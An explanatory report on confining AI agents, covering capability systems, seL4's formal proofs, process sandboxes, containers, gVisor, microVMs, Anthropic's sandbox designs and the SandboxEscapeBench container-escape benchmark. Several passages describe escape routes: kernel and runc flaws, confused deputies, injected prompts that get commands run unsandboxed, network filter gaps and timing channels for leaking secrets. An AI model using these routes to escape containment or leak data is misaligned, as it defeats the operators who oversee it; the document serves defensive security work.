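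Capabilities prevent confused deputy attacks in which the attacker designates a resource it has no right to use, but Rajani and colleagues proved that they do not prevent every confused deputy attack. An attacker can still influence how the deputy chooses among its own capabilities, for example by supplying a value that the deputy checks before deciding where to write. Rajani and colleagues identify restrictions under which capabilities alone are enough, but say these make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. They propose tracking where each value came from instead. Outside influence on choices is normal for an AI agent, since anything it reads can affect what it does next. Capabilities therefore limit the damage an agent can do under an attacker's influence, but they don't prevent that influence.

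### Can a program acquire more rights?

Starting a program with few rights does little to confine it if it can gain more later. An operator needs to know whether the program could ever obtain a certain right, given the rights that exist now and the rules for changing them. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) called this the safety problem and proved that no algorithm solves it for every system.

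Their model consists of the table of rights and a fixed set of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then performs a short list of steps, which can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a row or column. One command might check that a program owns a file and then give another program the right to read it. A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can ever put that right in a cell that lacked it. (The analyst first removes any trusted programs that could pass the right on but won't.)

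The proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of access rights. The machine moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to fixed rules. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of the tape by a program that owns the program for the next cell. The symbol in a cell is a right that its program has over itself. The machine's current state is another such right, held by the program for the cell the machine is reading. Each rule becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. When the machine reaches the end of the tape, a command creates another program to extend it. The right for the final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state, so an algorithm for deciding safety would solve a version of the halting problem.

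Like the undecidability argument about containing AI, this rules out a general method but leaves particular cases open. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems. They gave an algorithm for systems in which every command has a single step, but admitted that such systems are unrealistic. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two steps. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2006) found and corrected an error in the proof of how hard that case is. If a system can't create new programs or files, the question is decidable, but answering it may take an impractical amount of time.

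In the same year, Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder presented a system in which the problem is decidable. *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, explains that although the problem is undecidable in general, an algorithm can solve it for their system in time proportional to the system's size.

The take-grant model represents rights as arrows in a graph of programs and resources. A program with a "take" right over another can copy any right the other has. A program with a "grant" right over another can give the other copies of its own rights. Programs can also create new objects and give up rights. In the simplest case, where everything in the graph is an active program, a program can obtain a right exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows links it to a program that already has that right.

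Rights can pass in either direction along an arrow, because programs can cooperate. Suppose B can take rights from A, but A can't take rights from B. A creates a new object with take and grant rights over it. B takes the grant right from A and uses it to give the object a copy of a right that B holds. A then takes that right from the object. So the safety question comes down to whether two points in a graph are connected, which a computer can check quickly even when programs can create any number of new objects.

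Miller and Shapiro state the rule for capability systems as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no path joins two groups of programs, nothing either group does can create one. This analysis assumes the worst about every program, so it also applies to AI agents. Because of that assumption, it can show only that access can't pass between the groups or that it might. To learn more when a path exists, we have to examine the trusted program on that path and show that it passes on only what it should.

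### The proof of confinement in EROS

EROS was a research operating system that Jonathan Shapiro and others developed from 1991 to 2005. Its design followed that of KeyKOS, an earlier capability system that Hardy worked on. In 2000 Shapiro and Samuel Weber published a proof that EROS could confine an untrusted program. The property they proved is close to the one Lampson wanted. When a client asks for a new copy of a program, that copy can communicate outward only with the client, unless the client gives it further capabilities.

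A system program called a constructor creates the copy and can report to the client whether the copy will be confined. Shapiro's *Thinking About Capabilities* describes the test. The constructor inspects the capabilities that the new process will start with, without examining the program's code. It accepts a read-only capability if the capability is also what EROS calls "weak", which means that anything a program fetches through it becomes read-only and weak too. Without this rule, a program could fetch a write capability from a read-only folder and use it to escape confinement. The constructor also accepts a capability to another constructor whose products are confined. It rejects a capability for sending messages to an ordinary process, because the kernel can't determine what that process would do with them.

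Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a pocket calculator, in the days before wireless, from a manufacturer the customer doesn't trust. The calculator may give wrong answers, but the customer can safely enter financial data after checking that no wires come out of it.

The proof assumes that the kernel behaves as the mathematical model describes, that the client can confirm the constructor is genuine, and that the new process has storage no other program can touch. On the first assumption, Shapiro's 2004 slides state that nobody had verified the implementation or would do so. In a mailing-list message, Shapiro (2005) explained that the proof covers the algorithm, and that his group had also compared the real code with the model using model checking, an automated search through a system's possible states. He accepted that bugs were still possible.

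The proof also covers only overt communication, meaning the operations the system provides for passing data or capabilities. In another message, Shapiro explained why covert channels defeat the confinement of data but not of capabilities. A program can leak a password through such a channel, but it can't send a capability, because the receiver has no operation for turning a signal into one. The program could still use a capability on an outsider's behalf, but that access ends once the program is killed, as Shapiro wrote in a passage that his correspondent Brunswick (2005) quotes.

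This means the guarantee can rule out an AI agent deleting files for which it has no capability, however cleverly it behaves, but can't rule out the agent slowly leaking secrets it has read.

### Three objections

The first of three common objections was that capability systems can't confine anything. In 1984 Earl Boebert described an attack on a system with two levels of secrecy. Alice has low clearance and Bob has high clearance. Bob may read from the low-level memory but not write to it, a rule meant to stop him from passing secrets down. Alice stores her own capability to write to the low-level memory in that memory. Bob reads the capability and can now write secrets where Alice will find them.

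Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if programs can store capabilities in the same way as data. KeyKOS, EROS and most other capability systems keep capabilities and data apart, so Bob can have the right to read data from the low-level memory without the right to read capabilities from it, and the attack fails. Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's result holds where a system can't distinguish capabilities from data, as in some designs where a capability is a secret string of bits. Many of the keys and access tokens that agents use for online services are also secret strings. An agent that can read such a key can copy it into an email, and whoever receives the email can use the key.

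Another objection was that anyone with a capability can pass it to anyone else. Miller and colleagues trace this to a misleading comparison with physical keys, which people can copy and hand to whomever they like. In a capability system, Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she already has one that lets her send him messages. An operator who doesn't want her to share with Bob can withhold that capability. If the two can communicate, Alice can share her access or use it on Bob's behalf, but she could also act on his behalf under access lists.

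The last objection was that nobody can take a capability back, since only its holder can remove it. Miller and colleagues agree, but describe a workaround that David Redell published in 1974. If Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to a resource, she gives him a capability to a small program that forwards his requests to the resource, and she keeps a switch that turns the forwarding off. Anyone Bob shares his access with also depends on the forwarding program, so Alice can cut everyone off at once.

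This works only if Alice sets up the forwarder in advance. The forwarder's code also becomes part of the trusted computing base, although Miller and Shapiro's version is only a few lines long. The forwarder makes auditing harder too. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with permission to use a resource. Bob would not be on it, because he has permission to use only the forwarder.

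Gutmann (2015) criticised the paper *Capability Myths Demolished* in a mailing-list post of the same name, writing that one can "demolish" all sorts of myths with carefully chosen examples and solutions that don't have to work in practice. This criticism is weak on confinement and revocation, because KeyKOS and EROS implemented both, but it is stronger on adoption. Neumann and Watson (2010), who favour capabilities, wrote that capabilities had seen "relatively little use in general-purpose computing".

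### Capability systems in use

Capsicum, presented in 2010, adds capabilities to Unix without replacing it. FreeBSD, a Unix-like system, has included it since version 9. A program starts normally, opens the files and connections it needs, and then enters capability mode. From then on it can't look up files by name. It can use only the file descriptors it already has and any that other programs send it, and each descriptor can carry limited rights, such as reading without writing. FreeBSD's *Capsicum User Space Tests* note that a process can't leave capability mode once it has entered. If a malicious document then takes over a document converter, the attacker gets the input and output files but not the user's other files. However, a programmer usually has to reorganise the program so that it opens everything first.

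By contrast, a program compiled to WebAssembly, a portable format that began in web browsers, can do nothing outside its own memory except call functions that its host supplies. The WebAssembly System Interface, or WASI, is a standard set of such functions. Under WASI, the host can give a program a handle to one folder, and the program can then open files inside that folder but cannot name a file outside it. An earlier project, CloudABI, used Capsicum's model for the same purpose, but its developers dropped it in favour of WASI in 2020.

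Linux uses the word "capabilities" for a different feature, which divides the administrator's powers into a fixed set of flags. One flag allows a program to change the owner of any file on the system. Because such a flag isn't tied to a particular file, a program with a Linux capability may have far more access than a program with a capability in Dennis and Van Horn's sense.

Neumann and Watson's project, CHERI, puts capabilities into the processor, so hardware can enforce limits inside a program as well as between programs. Capsicum's enforcement depends on the whole FreeBSD kernel, which has no proof of correctness. The seL4 kernel also controls access through capabilities, and *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues) gives a machine-checked proof of an upper bound on how authority can change while the system runs.

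## What has been proved about the seL4 kernel?

A capability system is only as trustworthy as the kernel that enforces it, and the EROS proof covered the design of EROS but not its code. The developers of seL4, which took some of its ideas from EROS, proved that seL4's code follows its specification. They then proved that a kernel that follows this specification keeps programs within the rights they hold.

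### What a microkernel does

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where it can use all of the hardware. One flaw in it can defeat every protection built on it. Heiser (2026) concludes in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems contain thousands of bugs, based on the usual estimate of one to three per thousand lines of code. A microkernel includes only what has to run in privileged mode. File systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary programs, which the kernel isolates from one another.

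A kernel's small size makes a proof feasible, because verification effort grows with roughly the square of the specification's size. But small size alone isn't enough to ensure security, and Heiser cites critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built on microkernels.

When seL4 starts, it keeps a small, fixed amount of memory for itself and gives the first program capabilities to all the rest. That program can turn free memory into threads, address spaces and message endpoints, and give other programs capabilities to them. To send a message, a program needs an endpoint capability with the send right. To attach one of its own capabilities to the message, it also needs the grant right.

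The kernel records which capability each copy came from, so an owner can withdraw a capability and every copy derived from it, without the forwarding program that Redell's scheme needed. Programs must also supply the memory for any kernel object they request, so none of them can use up the kernel's memory and stop the others.

### Functional correctness

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. They wrote the specification in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. The specification describes what each system call does, but not how the kernel does it.

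Suppose the C code can take the kernel from state s to state s′, and state σ in the specification corresponds to s. The proof shows that the specification also allows a step from σ to some state σ′ that corresponds to s′. Since this holds for every step, it holds for any sequence of steps, so the C code can never reach a state that the specification rules out. Klein and colleagues proved this in two stages, using a more detailed specification between the original one and the C code.

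The proof assumes nothing about user programs, which may make any change to memory they can access. It therefore covers buggy and malicious programs, including those written by an AI agent. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, put it in an infinite loop or take it over with a malformed request.

The C code had about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000. The work took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and most of the rest on reusable tools. Much of the effort went into more than 150 invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every system call has to preserve. One is that a capability in use always points to an object of the right type. Student projects and a port to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144.

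A proof that the code matches its specification can't show that the specification is good. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could call it a proof that the code has precisely the same bugs as the specification. A kernel that gave every program every right could be proved correct if its specification called for that.

### Integrity

In 2011 Sewell and colleagues proved that the seL4 specification limits what programs can change. They describe a system by a policy, which is a graph of the components and the rights each may have over the others. A running system can hold hundreds of thousands of capabilities, and the policy reduces them to a few arrows, such as an arrow meaning that component A may send to endpoint E.

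The proof establishes two properties. Integrity means that when the kernel acts for a component, it changes only what the policy lets that component change. Authority confinement means that if all capabilities are within the policy before a system call, they are still within it afterwards. Both properties hold over any number of calls. In practice, according to microkerneldude's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* (2021), a process can't overwrite another's memory without explicit authorisation.

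The policy must not give a component to which the theorem applies complete control over another. If one component can send capabilities to another, the two count as a single component, much as in the take-grant model. The proof took 10,500 lines and about ten person-months, far less than the first one, because it built on the specification and the invariants. It required no changes to the kernel.

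Sewell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different secrecy levels, and must not let information pass between the networks. Its router is a complete copy of Linux, which nobody could verify. A small manager program starts the router with access to one network. To switch networks, the manager destroys that router and starts a fresh one. The integrity theorem limits what the router can do, however Linux behaves. It can't limit the manager in the same way, because the manager has enough authority to break the policy, so someone has to verify the manager's code separately.

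In a simpler arrangement, the operator trusts none of the components and fixes all the connections between them in advance. The kernel then works as a separation kernel, which makes one computer behave like several machines joined only by specified wires. A single policy covers the whole system, and the theorem applies to every component. Analysts had written security proofs for separation kernels before, including the commercial INTEGRITY-178B, but there they matched the mathematical model to the source code by hand.

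### Confidentiality

The developers completed a proof of confidentiality in 2013. The property is a form of noninterference, meaning that what a component sees doesn't depend on secrets it should not learn. One can test for this by comparing two runs of the system in which everything the component is allowed to learn about is the same, while everything else may differ, including other components' secrets. If the component sees the same thing at every step of both runs, it has learned nothing about the secrets.

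The policy can let information flow from A to B and from B to C, but not directly from A to C. B can then act as a filter, as a network proxy does.

Integrity carries over from the specification to the C code, but confidentiality might not. For example, if the specification allows a system call to return either 0 or 1, code that returns one bit of somebody's password would satisfy it. The developers therefore had to remove such choices from the specification.

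They also had to schedule components at fixed times. If one component could finish early and let the next start sooner, the start time could reveal information about the first. The proof originally required an unchanging timetable compiled into the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, has since added and verified a way to switch between timetables, for example to give virtual machines more time while they start up.

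### From C to machine code

The compiler that translates seL4's C code into machine code has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably some bugs. It may also interpret ambiguous parts of C differently from the proof. The developers therefore check the compiler's output. As microkerneldude explains, their tools convert both the C code and the machine code into a common form and prove the two equivalent, one short sequence at a time. This removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. The equivalence proof relies on automatic solvers, and the seL4 Foundation says that two of them don't provide the same level of assurance as Isabelle.

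None of these results covers every version of seL4. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the proofs Proofcraft announced in 2026.

| Processor and configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code | Runs virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, one board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
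| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, August 2026 | Not listed | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | See below | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V, with limits on processor time | Yes, June 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the fast message path | No | No | No | No |

The team extended the machine-code proof to 64-bit RISC-V, according to microkerneldude, but the Foundation lists that proof only for the 32-bit Arm board. The 64-bit Arm result matters most for agents because it combines security proofs with support for virtual machines. Barry (2026) reports that the proofs now include the virtual processors that guest operating systems use.

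All the proofs apply to a kernel running on a single processor core. Proofcraft is extending them to systems where each core runs its own copy of seL4.

### The assumptions

In 2026, two assumptions behind these proofs turned out to be partly false. One is that the kernel's assembly code is correct. On Arm, this code is about 340 lines, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw in how the kernel switched between programs in hypervisor mode, which could let one program overwrite a value in another's processor register. The flaw affected verified configurations because the proofs assume that switching works correctly.

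The other assumption is that the kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation hardware correctly. The same release fixed a cache-maintenance flaw, present in all previous versions, that could crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm, again including verified configurations. The functional correctness theorem rules out crashes only if this assumption holds.

The hardware must also match the formal model. A processor bug, a cosmic ray or an attack that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones can break any of the guarantees. The proofs don't cover the boot code. They also rely partly on a human argument about how the kernel accesses its own memory, and the proof assistant can't confirm that the developers have listed every condition this argument needs.

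Devices are a bigger concern in practice. Network cards and disks often write to memory without going through the processor's access checks, so a misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel. Many machines have an IOMMU, which restricts the memory a device can reach, but none of the verified configurations covers the code that controls it. The operator has to trust either that code or the drivers.

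Finally, the proof assistant, Isabelle, must check proofs correctly. The seL4 Foundation considers an error there very unlikely, since Isabelle has a small trusted core and a separate program can recheck its proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities, including in the proof checker of Lean, a different proof assistant. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so a false proof would have to get past all of them.

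After the July fixes, the developers audited the rest of the code that the proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the problems that the next release fixed. The known flaws lie outside the proofs, which is evidence that the proofs work. But an attacker can still exploit those flaws, so an operator who wants the guarantee needs to keep installing the fixes.

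### Timing channels and time protection

Many of the timing channels that the confidentiality proof leaves out use the processor's caches, which hold recently used data. When one program fills a shared cache, it pushes out another program's data and slows that program down, so the first can send a message by filling the cache or leaving it alone.

Time protection is a set of kernel mechanisms meant to block timing channels. The kernel divides large caches by giving each component memory that maps to a different part of the cache. It can't divide the small caches and branch predictors inside a core, so it resets them whenever it switches components. The reset may take longer if the previous component was busy, and the delay could reveal that, so the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed. Each component also gets its own copy of most of the kernel, because the kernel's code and data occupy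 the caches too.

The method needs processors that let software reset all of this hidden state, and many don't. It also doesn't stop programs on different cores from slowing each other down through the shared path to memory. Researchers have built time protection into experimental versions of seL4, but in March 2026 Heiser described the work on timing channels as still in progress. For now, an operator who can't accept the risk has to run the components on separate machines.

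### An agent's code on seL4

Suppose an agent writes code, and an operator runs that code in its own seL4 component, on a processor for which seL4 has all the security proofs. Besides its own memory, the component holds two capabilities. One lets it send messages to a network proxy through an endpoint, but doesn't include the grant right. The other lets it read a region of memory that contains the project's files, where the proxy also writes its replies. Another component, the vault, stores passwords and has no connection to the agent's component or the proxy.

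The integrity theorem implies that the agent's code can't change the project files, the vault or anything in the proxy's memory except its message buffer. The code can change its own memory, and delivering a message to the proxy changes that buffer and a few registers. Authority confinement means that the code can't acquire a capability that the policy doesn't allow. Both limits hold whatever the code tries.

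The confidentiality theorem implies that what the agent's code can observe doesn't depend on the passwords, apart from timing effects. The code therefore can't send them to the proxy, even in encoded form. It can send the proxy everything in the project files, because the policy allows that. An seL4 message of this kind goes through only when both sides are ready, so the agent's code can also detect when the proxy is busy. If the proxy also serves other components, this reveals something about their traffic.

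Most agents expect an ordinary Linux system, so the component would probably contain a virtual machine running Linux. The theorems cover the confinement of this guest as a whole, but not the separation of programs inside it. If the agent runs two tools in the same guest, one may be able to read the other's data. Each guest also has a monitor program, which on seL4 is an ordinary process with limited rights, so in a verified configuration, taking it over shouldn't help an attacker reach other guests. seL4's support for virtual machines on x86 has no proof, and the July release also fixed a flaw on x86 that let a malicious monitor and guest together run their own code inside the kernel.

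The network driver has to be trusted because its device may write directly to memory. An operator can put an existing Linux driver in a separate virtual machine, but the IOMMU then has to confine the device, and the proofs don't cover the IOMMU.

The kernel proofs don't cover how the proxy chooses which requests to forward. A proxy that allows all traffic to a permitted address would not have stopped the Cowork leak. The proxy can also become a confused deputy, because it has network access that the agent's code lacks.

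The policy may also be wrong. If someone leaves a credentials file among the project files, the kernel will correctly let the agent read it. The software that sets up the initial capabilities may make mistakes too, and the Foundation lists a proof of that step only for the 32-bit Arm board. Andronick writes in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a verified kernel doesn't make the whole system verified, because the system's design and initialisation are key.

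### Is seL4 too limited for agents?

Little published work from 2025 or 2026 applies seL4, or any verified hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines), to AI agents. The closest project may be Atoll, a cloud platform that the company Neutrality is building on seL4. The seL4 Foundation says Atoll provides a mathematical proof of isolation between customers' workloads, which could include agents. Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2025) announced a firewall on seL4 in which each module runs in its own address space. The firewall resembles the proxy in the example, but its developers call it a proof of concept with very limited functionality.

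One objection is that seL4 can't do what agents need. An agent that compiles large programs and runs browsers needs a full operating system and usually several processor cores, but seL4 has no file system, network software or drivers of its own. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes." He also says that most successful deployments were by teams that had close help from seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university.

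Speed is not the main problem. Klein and colleagues measured 224 processor cycles for a one-way message, or about 0.4 microseconds on their 532 MHz test board. A comparable kernel with message code written by hand in assembly took 206 cycles. A language model often takes seconds to produce its next tool call, so a few extra messages per call would make no noticeable difference. Running Linux as a guest adds more overhead, though Heiser and Elphinstone cite a 1997 result of only a few percent on an earlier kernel in the same family. That test used an adapted version of Linux on old hardware, so it is weak evidence about an agent's workload today.

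Guest systems can supply the missing software, and newer frameworks reduce the need for expertise. LionsOS, an open-source system built on seL4, consists mostly of components with fewer than 500 lines of code. Its driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Systems built on seL4 are already in use, including in NIO's electric cars, but cars run a fixed set of programs chosen by engineers. The restriction to one core and the lack of security proofs for x86, which many cloud servers use, are more serious for agents.

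The effort needed to write proofs may soon matter less. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 software libraries. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the software behind the messaging app Signal. Similar methods could plausibly verify the proxy and the drivers in the example.

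People would still have to get the specifications right. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which no proof checks against what their users want.

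## How strong are the sandboxes agents run in?

Most agents run in sandboxes on top of Linux, macOS or Windows, and few run on a verified kernel. Engineers have tested and hardened the common sandbox designs, but none has a proof of isolation like seL4's. The designs differ mainly in how much of the host machine's software the confined code can reach, because a flaw in any of that software may let the code escape.

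### Process sandboxes

A program uses system calls to get files, memory and network connections from the kernel. A process sandbox runs the program directly on the host and has the kernel block some of those calls. On Linux, seccomp checks each call against a list, and bubblewrap restricts the files and network connections available to the program. Seatbelt does a similar job on macOS.

Such a sandbox starts quickly and needs no second operating system, but the program still makes calls to the host's own kernel. If a permitted call has a serious flaw, the program may be able to take over the machine. According to the documentation for gVisor, a sandbox Google developed, a list of permitted calls gives meaningful protection only if someone tailors it to the program. That is hard for an agent, which may run a compiler in one step and a browser in the next, because a list broad enough for both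 leaves most of the kernel exposed.

Programs outside the sandbox can also undo its protection. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, reports this weakness in coding agents, where a trusted program outside the sandbox reads what the agent wrote inside it. If the program acts on that text, it uses rights the agent lacks, which makes it a confused deputy. A stricter list of allowed system calls wouldn't help, because the sandboxed program hasn't broken any rule.

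### Containers

A container has its own files, process list and network settings, but it still uses the host's kernel. Docker is the best-known tool for running containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) says that the largest AI providers typically use stronger isolation, while much open-source agent software relies on standard Docker containers.

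Some container escapes come from the software that sets containers up. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) describes three flaws in runc, the program that starts most containers, with severity scores of 7.3 out of 10. (CNCF, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, is the part of the Linux Foundation that looks after much of this software.)

Other escapes exploit flaws in the kernel. A Linux flaw called Copy Fail, disclosed in 2026, let an ordinary program change the kernel's in-memory copies of files. All the containers on a machine share those copies, so code in one customer's container could affect every other customer on that machine. E2B, which sells sandboxes that each have their own kernel, reports that the flaw did not affect its product.

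Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises against relying on a standard container as a strong boundary. According to Marchand and colleagues' summary of its guidance, operators should use at least a virtual machine and place further restrictions on the container inside it.

### gVisor

gVisor runs containers too, but puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux's system calls, file systems and networking. Its developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. Perot and Chen (2026), in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*, name Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among its users.

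When a program in the sandbox makes a system call, gVisor handles it in these steps:

1. A component called the platform intercepts the call before the host's kernel can carry it out, and redirects it to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry answers from its own records if it can. A program that asks for its process number gets one from the Sentry's table, without any call to the host.
3. If the Sentry needs the host's help, it makes a call of its own. Suppose one sandboxed program is waiting for data from another. The Sentry may ask the host's kernel to pause a thread until the data arrives, so the host receives a request to wait and not the original request to read.
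4. For files outside the sandbox, the Sentry relies on a helper process with slightly more rights, the Gofer, which can hand it a file descriptor.

The Gofer used to carry out every file operation. According to Edera, which sells a competing product, current versions by default let the Sentry access files directly through the descriptors it receives, which is faster. The Sentry's file access then resembles that of a Capsicum program, which can use only the descriptors it holds.

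The host's kernel therefore receives a limited set of calls, all made by the Sentry. gVisor's *Security Model* lists calls for copying and closing file descriptors, waiting, timers, signals, reading and writing files, and sending packets through a virtual network device. In the usual configuration, the Sentry can't start programs on the host or open its own network connections there. Sandboxed programs can't use features that the Sentry doesn't implement, so some software doesn't work.

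An attacker trying to escape through system calls would normally have to take over the Sentry and then exploit the host's kernel through the few calls the Sentry is allowed to make. The Sentry and the host's kernel share no code, so a single bug is unlikely to defeat both. *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (Voznika, 2020) describes a flaw in Linux's networking code that allowed escapes from ordinary containers but did not affect gVisor. It also notes that gVisor can have vulnerabilities of its own.

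*A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) found that "secure containers", a group that includes gVisor, generally caused the host to run more kernel functions than other designs did. This seems to contradict the account above, but the number of functions doesn't measure how much control an attacker has over them. A program in an ordinary container sets the details of each system call to the host, whereas under gVisor the Sentry sets them.

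gVisor doesn't stop attacks that exploit the processor itself, including many timing channels. It also can't protect anything the operator has deliberately made available to the sandbox, so an agent with access to a customer database can still leak it.

How much gVisor slows an agent down depends on the work. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured start-up times of 0.57 seconds for Docker and 0.68 seconds for gVisor. Once running, programs that make many system calls slow down more. *Putting a Padlock on Lambda* (2023) summarises an earlier comparison that found system calls, memory allocation and networking significantly slower in gVisor than in Docker. Perot and Chen accept that gVisor is often slower on work that reads and writes a lot of data, which includes compiling large projects. Google and some other companies use modified Linux kernels that reduce the problem, but the Linux maintainers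 have not accepted those changes.

gVisor's developers continuously test the Sentry with automatically generated inputs and investigate crashes in real use. stack.watch's *Google Gvisor* counts three published vulnerabilities in 2018, none from 2019 to 2023, one in 2024, three in 2025 and two in 2026, a year that its count covers only in part. One of those from 2025, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-2713 Detail*, let unprivileged users access restricted files because a gVisor process started with excessive permissions.

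These counts are hard to compare with those for other products because, according to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, the project generally assigns public vulnerability numbers only to flaws that cross the sandbox boundary and don't require control over the sandbox's configuration. The recent increase could also mean that more people or AI agents are looking for flaws. Perot and Chen, who work on gVisor, describe its security as empirically equivalent to that of virtual machines, but this judgement, like an attack success rate, is about past attacks.

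### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, which handles system calls from the programs inside. When this guest kernel needs the disk or network, it uses a simulated device. The processor then pauses the guest and passes control to the hypervisor on the host.

Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, runs small virtual machines called microVMs. *Mewz* (2024) explains that Firecracker uses KVM, the virtualisation code in the Linux kernel, and simulates as few devices as possible. Fewer devices mean less host code for a guest to attack. Vercel, a cloud company, describes microVMs as the standard way for agents to run untrusted code.

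Each virtual machine needs its own memory and has to start its own kernel. Firecracker took 2.4 seconds to start in the tests in *Goldilocks Isolation*, about four times as long as Docker. The paper presents a competing system, and it tested Firecracker through additional container software. Operators can avoid the delay at launch by starting virtual machines in advance and leaving them idle.

A microVM would contain Copy Fail, because the affected kernel belongs to a single guest, but the microVM still depends on the host's kernel, which has flaws too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a flaw that let a guest read the host's memory in Vercel's live sandboxes. Researchers also ran code on the host, but only in laboratory tests. gVisor's developers had already warned that the host code behind a simulated device can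 be more complex than a simple system call, so virtualisation hardware doesn't automatically make a system safer.

The connections that make a virtual machine useful, such as shared folders and network access, can also fail. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw* (2026) describes how code inside one of Docker's sandboxes could read and change files on the user's Mac outside the shared workspace. Docker fixed the flaw, and there were no reports of attacks using it. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security company AIR found a flaw in Vercel's network filter that let code send data to unapproved destinations without breaking out of its microVM. Vercel, which has offered $1 million in a public challenge to break its sandbox, accepts that an agent needs only one overlooked network path to get out.

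### Anthropic's three products

Anthropic uses a different sandbox design for each of three products, depending on what the agent needs to access and whether its users can supervise it.

Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers and keeps the files for only one session. Because no code runs on the user's computer, the sandbox mainly has to protect Anthropic's systems and isolate customers from one another. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and no direct access to the user's files.

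Claude Code needs access to the user's own files and tools. Most of its users are developers, who can judge whether a shell command is dangerous, so Anthropic first relied on them to approve risky actions. When users began approving requests without much thought, the company added a process sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. This reduced approval requests by 84%. However, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, and a tired user or a persuasive injected prompt can get that process to run a command unsandboxed.

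Cowork's users are less likely to understand shell commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. Cowork's virtual machine uses the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows, and the user's stored credentials stay outside it. Cowork can make the shared folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions.

At first, Cowork's harness ran inside the virtual machine along with the agent's code, so no outside process could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the harness out and left code execution inside, which it says had little effect on security. It also moved locally installed tools out, partly because some have to work with other programs on the computer. The virtual machine doesn't confine those tools, so users or administrators have to decide whether to trust them.

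The virtual machine also made it harder for companies to monitor Cowork. Many companies install security software that checks each computer for suspicious activity, but this software detects the virtual machine only as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, which Anthropic acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. By contrast, gVisor can report on activity inside the sandbox because the Sentry handles the system calls.

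Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors have been dependable, and that the failures were in components it had built around them. This supports using mature software, but ordinary use tests a sandbox less than an agent trying to escape would.

### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models can break out of containers. Each scenario gives a model a shell in a container with a known weakness. The model has to read a file on the host without being told what the weakness is. The host is itself a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still isolated from real systems.

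Of the 18 scenarios, four involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the software and settings that run a container, and six involve the kernel. An expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others rated them independently as a check. The easiest are configuration mistakes that a specialist could exploit in under ten minutes, while the hardest would take one to two hours.

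Nine models made five attempts at each scenario, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Many attempts cost about a dollar. The researchers later added newer models and allowed them 100 million tokens. The table shows success rates for selected models.

| Model | Token limit | Levels 1–2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
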